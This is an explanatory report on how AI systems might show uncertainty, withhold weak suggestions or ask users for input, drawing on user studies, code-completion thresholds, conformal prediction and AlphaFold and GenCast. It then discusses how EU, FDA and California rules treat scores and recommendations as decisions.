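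The edit-based highlights came from people who had already worked on the same three tasks, an advantage that a product wouldn't have. A company with records of its users' edits could train a model to predict edits in new code, but the study doesn't show how well that would work. The highlights also mark only what people change, so they can miss errors. Deleting the "0" was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still failed in one rare case they didn't cover.

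*SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates uncertainty for separate passages of an answer, warns that users may assume someone has checked the unmarked passages. The risk is greatest for false claims that a model repeats in every sample, because methods based on agreement between samples miss them. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

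#### One score, a score for each step, or a score for each word

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail in showing a model's uncertainty. In the study, 192 people without medical jobs answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument, or red shading on improbable words. They could also follow links or search the web.

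| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each argument | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

No display significantly changed accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the model more often, by about as much when it was wrong (51.7% to 57.3%) as when it was right (82.7% to 88.6%). Perhaps people took the many unshaded words as a sign that the model's confidence was high for most of its answer.

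People who saw the diagram of arguments were less confident in their own answers, yet they did less outside checking. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant explained that the tool had already summarized the key information. The diagram contained arguments as well as scores, so the extra text may have reduced checking more than the display of uncertainty did.

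Villavicencio and colleagues took the word scores from token probabilities but had the model state the other scores, so the scores differed in how they were produced as well as in their level of detail. They also kept high confidence scores for wrong answers, to match what current methods produce. A better measure of uncertainty might have helped more. Still, the results give developers no reason to expect that finer detail will make people more careful.

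Readers also doubt passages for their own reasons. In the *U-Lens* study (2026), 12 people marked the parts of long answers that seemed uncertain, explained why, and said what information would help them decide what to do next. This is a small study of what readers want, but it starts from their doubts, whereas most highlighting is based on the model's uncertainty.

### Withholding weak suggestions

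A programming assistant that offers to complete code as the programmer types should sometimes show nothing, because every suggestion takes time to read. Suppose reading one takes 3 seconds, and accepting it saves 15 seconds of typing. An accepted suggestion then saves 12 seconds overall and a rejected one wastes 3, so the assistant should show a suggestion only if the probability that the programmer will accept it is above 3/(12+3), or 0.2. This threshold is low because an unwanted suggestion wastes only a few seconds.

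*When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) derives its threshold from losses of time like these and uses records of programmers working with GitHub Copilot to train a model that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion. In records from 535 programmers, the method would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and the programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. For every 1,000 suggestions, it would have hidden about 240 that the programmers rejected and 13 that they accepted.

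The programmers in those records saw every suggestion, so the result doesn't show how they would work with fewer. A rejected suggestion may still have given someone an idea, and an accepted one may contain a bug. *When to Show a Suggestion?* also warns that a system built to maximize acceptance would favor short suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little typing.

In the code editor Cursor, the suggestion model learns to apply a threshold itself. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. With these rewards, the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 0.25/(0.75+0.25), or 25%. The actual reward also takes the suggestion's length into account, which may reduce the bias toward short suggestions. Each round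 of training uses fresh user data, which takes about two hours to collect.

Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. In that case, nearly all of the reduction was in suggestions that users would have rejected. These are the company's own figures, and they measure acceptance rather than the quality of the finished code.

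Jain, citing an analysis by the programmer Parth Thakkar, describes a separate filter in an older version of Copilot. The filter combined 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. In both products, the user sees no probability and can't tell whether a blank space means the software had no suggestion or withheld a weak one. That matters little in a code editor, where the programmer can keep typing, but it would matter in a tool that warns of drug interactions.

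### Acting, asking or staying silent

Software can also ask the user what they want. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for choosing between these options and describes LookOut, an assistant for the email program Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether to do so, or do nothing.

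The rule gives each option a value for the case where the user wants the service and another for the case where they don't, then picks the option with the highest expected value. Here is an invented example:

| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Stay silent | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If $p$ is the probability that the user wants an appointment, filling it in has an expected value of $p$, asking has $0.7 + 0.1p$, and staying silent has $1 - 0.8p$. Asking beats silence when

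$$0.7 + 0.1p > 1 - 0.8p,$$

which means that $p$ is above 0.33. Filling in the appointment beats asking when $p$ is above 0.78. LookOut would therefore stay silent below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.78, and act above 0.78. If the user were busier and an unwanted question were worth only 0.4, asking would be best only between 0.50 and 0.67.

Horvitz let users set these values or choose the two thresholds directly, and pointed out that choosing a threshold implicitly assumes some values. LookOut could also be less specific when its confidence was low. If a message mentioned a meeting "next week," it opened the calendar to that week instead of picking a day. A chatbot could do the same by naming a group of mushrooms instead of a species.

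#### What clarifying questions do to checking

Chatbots now often ask questions before they answer, which may have a drawback that the rule leaves out. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before they saw a recommendation. Everyone did three tasks, and in two of them the recommendation broke a requirement stated in the task, such as having a lock in place within a week.

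People who answered the questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They also spent less time reviewing its recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake about a topic the assistant had asked about. For instance, if it had asked whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, they might overlook an installation date that was too late.

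Most participants had said they often or always check details when they use AI, but mistakes like these are hard to spot. In a pilot study with 21 people, only six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error. Zheng and colleagues also tailored the recommendations to people's answers, as a real assistant would, so the study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer. Either way, asking people about their preferences is a poor substitute for prompting them to check the result.

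### Asking for the user's judgment first

An interface can also hide the model's answer until the user has given their own. The user then has to think about the question, and if the two answers differ, they know there is something to resolve.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interface designs that made people answer before seeing an AI's suggestion, wait for it or click to see it. In the experiment, which had 199 participants and predates today's chatbots, people followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which gives companies a reason not to use them.

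People who have committed to an answer may also hold on to it when they shouldn't. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right, and were less likely to ask a colleague about a disagreement. Asking users to answer first therefore makes most sense where they tend to follow a model too readily, as in the film experiments, and know enough to form a useful opinion, unlike a beginner trying to identify an orange mushroom.

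### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Instead of one answer, an interface can show a set of answers that is likely to contain the right one. Conformal prediction is a way to build such sets so that, for example, at least 90% of them contain the right answer. For the mushroom app, it could work like this:

1. Collect 99 photographs of mushrooms that experts have identified and that the app has not trained on.
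2. For each photograph, record the probability that the app gives to the right species.
3. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and find the 90th. Suppose it is 0.04.
4. For a new photograph, show every species with a probability of at least 0.04.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90. If it is, the app gives the correct species a probability of at least 0.04, so that species is in the set. This holds even if the app's probabilities are badly calibrated, although worse probabilities lead to larger sets.

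For the orange mushroom, the set would be "chanterelle or jack-o'-lantern," because the jack-o'-lantern's 0.05 is above the threshold of 0.04. If the app had given the chanterelle 0.97 and the jack-o'-lantern 0.03, the set would contain only the chanterelle. A 90% guarantee is too weak for the cook, since one set in ten may omit the right species. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 identified photographs, and with fewer the method has to list every species.

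The guarantee is also an average over all photographs. If 5% of them show jack-o'-lanterns, the sets could omit the right answer for every one of those photographs and still meet the 90% target. A developer who cares about poisonous species should therefore set a separate cutoff for each species, using enough photographs of each.

#### Do sets help people decide?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same guarantee. Conformal sets are larger when the model's uncertainty is higher, so their size gives people information about that uncertainty. The comparison shows that this variation in size helps, but it does not show that sets are better than a single answer with a calibrated probability.

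Other results depend on the task. In an image-labeling experiment by Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), conformal sets were no better than a model's top answer, and sometimes worse, for easy images like those the model had trained on. They helped with images unlike the training images, especially when the sets were small.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is underdefined, whereas decision theory specifies how to use a calibrated probability. The app would show the same two species whether their probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05 or 0.50 and 0.50. The cook can assume the worst in both cases and throw the mushroom away, but the person with the diary has to write down one name, and an unordered set doesn't show which is likelier. The app could also show each species' probability, but then the user would have to interpret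 percentages again.

### Proteins and weather

In two scientific fields, users already see generated output together with its uncertainty. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, called residues. Its public database colors each residue by a confidence score from 0 to 100: dark blue above 90, light blue from 70 to 90, yellow from 50 to 70, and orange below 50. AlphaFold 3 (2024), which generates shapes from random noise much as image generators do, uses the same color scale. The colors show a biologist where the prediction is reliable, such as in the protein's core, and where it isn't, such as at a loose end.

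The score predicts how closely the distances between a residue and its neighbors would match those in an experimentally determined structure, and is not a probability. Two parts of a protein can each be dark blue and still be in the wrong position relative to each other, so the database has a separate plot of the expected error in their relative position. A chatbot's answer can fail in the same way if each sentence is right but the conclusion doesn't follow.

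Weather forecasters estimate uncertainty by running a forecast many times. Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024) generates each forecast from different random noise, and if 35 of 50 forecasts have rain, the chance of rain is about 70%. In the company's comparison with the leading conventional system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, GenCast did better on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable and lead time. The public usually sees only the percentage, and each person can decide whether to carry an umbrella.

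This is the same idea as asking a chatbot a question many times and counting the answers, except that GenCast learned from weather records rather than from what people wrote about the weather. The share of its forecasts with rain is therefore an estimate of how often it rains.

Researchers in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction can also check their results. Instruments around the world soon record the weather that was forecast. Laboratories keep determining new protein structures, and a regular competition tests predictions on structures that nobody has published yet. Developers can therefore correct their confidence scores and show users how reliable the scores have been. But if someone asks a chatbot whether to accept a job, nobody records what the right answer would have been. Programming is closer to weather forecasting, because tests and edits soon reveal many errors.

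### What Google and Apple advise

Google's *People + AI Guidebook* tells designers to decide whether to show confidence at all, and to test this with users. It advises against showing confidence that would mislead people or wouldn't affect what they do. Designers who do show it can use a category such as "high," a few of the best alternative outputs, a number or a chart. The guidebook warns that users need a good understanding of probability to interpret numbers. It recommends showing alternative outputs when the model's confidence is low, because they prompt users to rely on their own judgment.

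Apple is more reluctant to show numbers in its *Human Interface Guidelines*. It advises designers to find out what a model's confidence values mean, then translate them into something people already understand. A travel app, for example, could say that now is a good time to buy a ticket instead of giving the probability that the price will rise. Apple recommends numbers where people expect statistics, as in weather forecasts and sports. Its suggestion to change the display at different levels of confidence is close to Horvitz's rule. A photo app could label a face when confidence is high and otherwise ask the user to confirm.

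Under Apple's advice, the developer decides how bad each possible mistake would be for the user. But users differ, and "Now is a good time to buy" may be right for someone who must travel and wrong for someone who might cancel. The advice also works best when the model makes one prediction at a time, whereas a chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims.

Interfaces can also show sources, which let users check a claim directly. In a survey by Warren and colleagues, people used sources far more often than confidence ratings. In their experiment, participants rated whether the answer contained enough information to judge its accuracy. Those who saw source icons with matching wording rated it 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for those who saw a prominent confidence bubble. The difference is small, and several interviewees said they don't always open the sources.

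### When a plain recommendation is enough

There is a good case for showing only one answer. A driver at a junction has no time to compare the probabilities of two routes, and a programmer may see hundreds of suggestions a day. Many people misread percentages, as the interviews in the previous section showed. In the medical experiment, showing a single score also made people less confident in their answers without making them more accurate.

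Whether users lose anything by seeing a recommendation instead of a probability depends on how much their thresholds for acting differ. Suppose everyone's threshold is between 0.6 and 0.8. At a probability of 0.95 all of them should act, and at 0.30 none of them should, so showing the number wouldn't change what anyone ought to do. But at 0.70 some should act and others shouldn't, so any single recommendation will be wrong for some of them. An app could therefore give a plain recommendation when the probability is outside this range and show the number when it is inside.

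The mushroom app's users have confidence thresholds ranging from 0.5, for recording a mushroom in a diary, to 0.999, for eating it. For most photographs, the model's confidence will fall between the two. Asking "Do you want to eat it?" solves most of this problem by dividing users into two groups. Thresholds are similar within each, so the app can give each group a plain recommendation.

The threshold for making a recommendation also has to reflect how mistakes affect the user, not only the company. A shop that earns money from every sale may set a lower threshold for "You'll love this" than its customers would. The developer also needs to confirm with graded answers that the probabilities are accurate near the threshold, because small errors there can change the recommendation.

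A plain recommendation is harder to justify when the user has relevant information that the model lacks. A drug dose that is right for most adults may be dangerous for a patient with kidney disease. If the screen shows only the dose, the patient has no reason to mention the disease. Adding "This dose assumes healthy kidneys" would give them a reason, even without a confidence score.

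## When the law treats a score as a decision

A developer who turns a probability into a recommendation has made part of the user's decision. In the European Union, a company can be legally responsible for a decision even if it only calculates the probability and another company makes the choice. American rules for medical software and for firing employees also depend on how people use a score or recommendation.

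### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders how creditworthy people are. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behavior to estimate the probability that the person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

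Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision. The case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

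The GDPR doesn't define "decision," and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's calculation of that probability from personal data was automated processing. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

The Court applied "solely automated" to the calculation of the score, not to the bank's choice. This implies that a bank can't take the score outside Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal.

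The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. People can demand meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the bank's decision were the only one that counted, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give OQ this information, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't have it.

#### How this fits with decision theory

The ruling is consistent with the claim that a probability lacks payoffs. The bank supplies the payoffs and uses them to set a threshold. After that, only the score varies between applicants, so it determines who gets a loan. Suppose a bank gains €500 if a borrower repays and loses €9,500 if they don't. Its threshold is a repayment probability of 9,500/10,000, or 0.95. If an incorrect entry lowers someone's SCHUFA score from 0.96 to 0.94, the bank refuses the loan, although its policy hasn't changed.

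#### Limits and later developments

The ruling covers a credit agency's score when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The Court gave no figure for how strongly, and the phrase "almost all cases" leaves it unclear whether the ruling applies to a bank that follows the score 60% of the time.

The Court did not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent, provided there are safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision. The Court left it to the German court to check whether German law validly authorized SCHUFA's scoring.

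In a February 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court ruled on what people can find out about such scores. A phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

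In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the same decision. The change would affect when automated decisions are allowed, not whether a score counts as one.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment and credit assessment. Three of its articles bear on confidence:

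- **Article 13** requires enough transparency for the organization using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's expected accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.
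- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions must declare that level and the measures used.

None of these articles expressly requires a system to display its confidence in each output. Like a chatbot's standing notice, the accuracy figure doesn't show which outputs to doubt, because it is an average over a test. The instructions go to the organization using the system, such as a bank, not to the loan applicant. A provider might still decide that confidence scores are the best way to make output interpretable, but it would need to test them, since people often misread percentages or follow wrong advice anyway.

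These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on July 27 and postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems in listed fields and from August 2, 2028, to systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Commission also has to issue guidelines on some of the high-risk requirements, including risk management (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Guidelines or technical standards could be more specific about confidence than the Act is.

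### Medical recommendations in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law excludes some software that helps health care professionals make decisions. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance dated January 29, the FDA explains how it interprets the four conditions for this exclusion:

1. The software doesn't analyze medical images, signals or patterns, such as a heart trace.
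2. It works with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a professional, without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Software can meet the third condition if it gives a ranked list of treatments, but not if it gives a specific diagnosis or instruction. However, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the rules for devices when software gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't changed its reading of the law, so the rules still apply to this software even though the FDA chooses not to enforce them. It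 also notes that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should judge whether a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate."

In one of the FDA's examples, software may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable," but the FDA gives no figure. If missing a disease is 200 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, even a 1% chance of the disease justifies the test. A doctor who sees only the most likely diagnosis may not learn of that chance.

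#### Risk scores

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that produced a risk probability or score could not qualify for the exclusion from medical device regulation. The new version drops that language, according to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, and gives examples of risk scores for which the FDA doesn't plan to enforce the device rules.

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still intends to regulate as a device |
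|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours, or one that also uses genetic data of unproven relevance |
| Risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, to help with planning | Risk of death in the hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

Both columns contain probabilities. The difference between them depends on how much time the doctor has and whether the data have an accepted medical meaning. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases in an emergency because there is too little time to consider other information.

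#### Reviewing the basis

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing the software's inputs, method, data and test results in plain language, and by pointing out missing information about the patient. The FDA doesn't list a confidence score for each of the software's recommendations among the things to include.

In one example, software suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and doctors have enough time to consider its suggestions. The software still fails the fourth condition because doctors can't see which information it used or which variables mattered most. They also don't have enough detail about the training and test data to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. Adding "90% confident" to the suggestion wouldn't give them any of this information.

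### California's law on firing and discipline

California governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on September 30, 2026, that limits how employers can use automated systems to discipline or fire people. Employers may not rely solely on such a system, but they may rely on it primarily if a person corroborates the result. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* described the law more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

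The reviewer can corroborate the output with the information behind it or with other evidence, such as personnel records and witness interviews, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output.

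For example, software that reads timecards might identify an employee as chronically absent. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* explains that the employer can't use that output if the personnel file shows the employee was on protected leave. The software may have counted the absences correctly, but it didn't have the reason for them, so a confidence score based only on the timecards wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

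The law takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance*, although the article with the timecard example gives January 1. The law doesn't cover hiring or promotion, which a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered.

### Comparing the tests

| Rule | Form of the output | How far people depend on it | Whether a person can review its basis |
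|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | A probability can be enough | Decisive: a third party must draw strongly on the score | People can ask for human intervention and an explanation |
| AI Act | Covers predictions, recommendations and decisions | Can exempt a system that doesn't materially influence decisions | Users must be able to interpret and override the output |
| FDA guidance | Options are treated more leniently than instructions | The professional must not rely primarily on the software | Decisive |
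| California's law | Covers scores, classifications and recommendations | Decisive: "solely" is banned and "primarily" creates duties | A person must corroborate the output |

The form of an output is the easiest of these to check before anyone uses the software, but also the easiest for a developer to change. For example, a developer could turn a single recommendation into a list by adding two poor alternatives, without giving the doctor a real choice.

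How much the decision depends on the score is closer to what matters to the person affected, but it is hard to measure. If a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores, it may be following the scores, or its own checks may lead to the same result. A regulator would learn more from cases where the score and the other evidence conflict. If the bank still follows the score in nearly all of those cases, it is drawing strongly on the score.

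A test of whether someone can review the basis for an output has a different weakness, because people who can review it may not do so. California avoids part of this problem by requiring the reviewer to corroborate the output, not just have access to the evidence.

### How the rules might apply to a chatbot

None of the rulings or guidance above concerns a chatbot's recommendation specifically, so the following applications are analysis rather than settled law.

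Suppose a company sells a lender a chatbot that reads loan applications and writes "I recommend declining this one." The recommendation contains no probability, but if the lender nearly always follows it, the applicant is in much the same position as OQ. The Court's concern about a gap in protection would apply to a written recommendation as much as to a score. The seller could reply that the ruling covers only probability values from credit agencies, or that the seller only processes data on the lender's behalf. If the second argument holds, the question is whether the lender's own staff really decide. Guidelines from EU data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful, so having a clerk approve every recommendation without considering it probably wouldn't be enough.

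A chatbot sold for assessing people's creditworthiness would probably be high-risk under the AI Act. A general chatbot probably wouldn't be high-risk just because someone asks it whether to accept a job. But a company that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants could take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, including declaring the system's accuracy. To do that, it would have to decide what counts as a correct ranking.

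A chatbot that gives a doctor several treatment options with their sources could meet the FDA's third condition. The fourth would be harder to meet, because the chatbot's explanation may be plausible without reflecting how it arrived at the recommendation, and the doctor would also need information about its data and testing. If the doctor uploads a photograph of a rash for diagnosis, the chatbot fails the first condition, because the FDA counts any image that software analyzes for a medical purpose as a medical image. Software intended to give patients medical recommendations is a device under the FDA's reading, although the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Whether a general chatbot counts as such software depends largely on what its provider intends it to do.

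California's law probably covers a manager who gives a chatbot an employee's records and asks whether to fire the employee. The manager couldn't act on the answer alone. Asking the chatbot again wouldn't count as corroboration, because a person has to corroborate the answer and repeated answers can share the same error. An employer might argue that the law doesn't cover a long, balanced assessment, because its definition of an automated system refers to "simplified output." That argument would be weak if the assessment ended by recommending dismissal.
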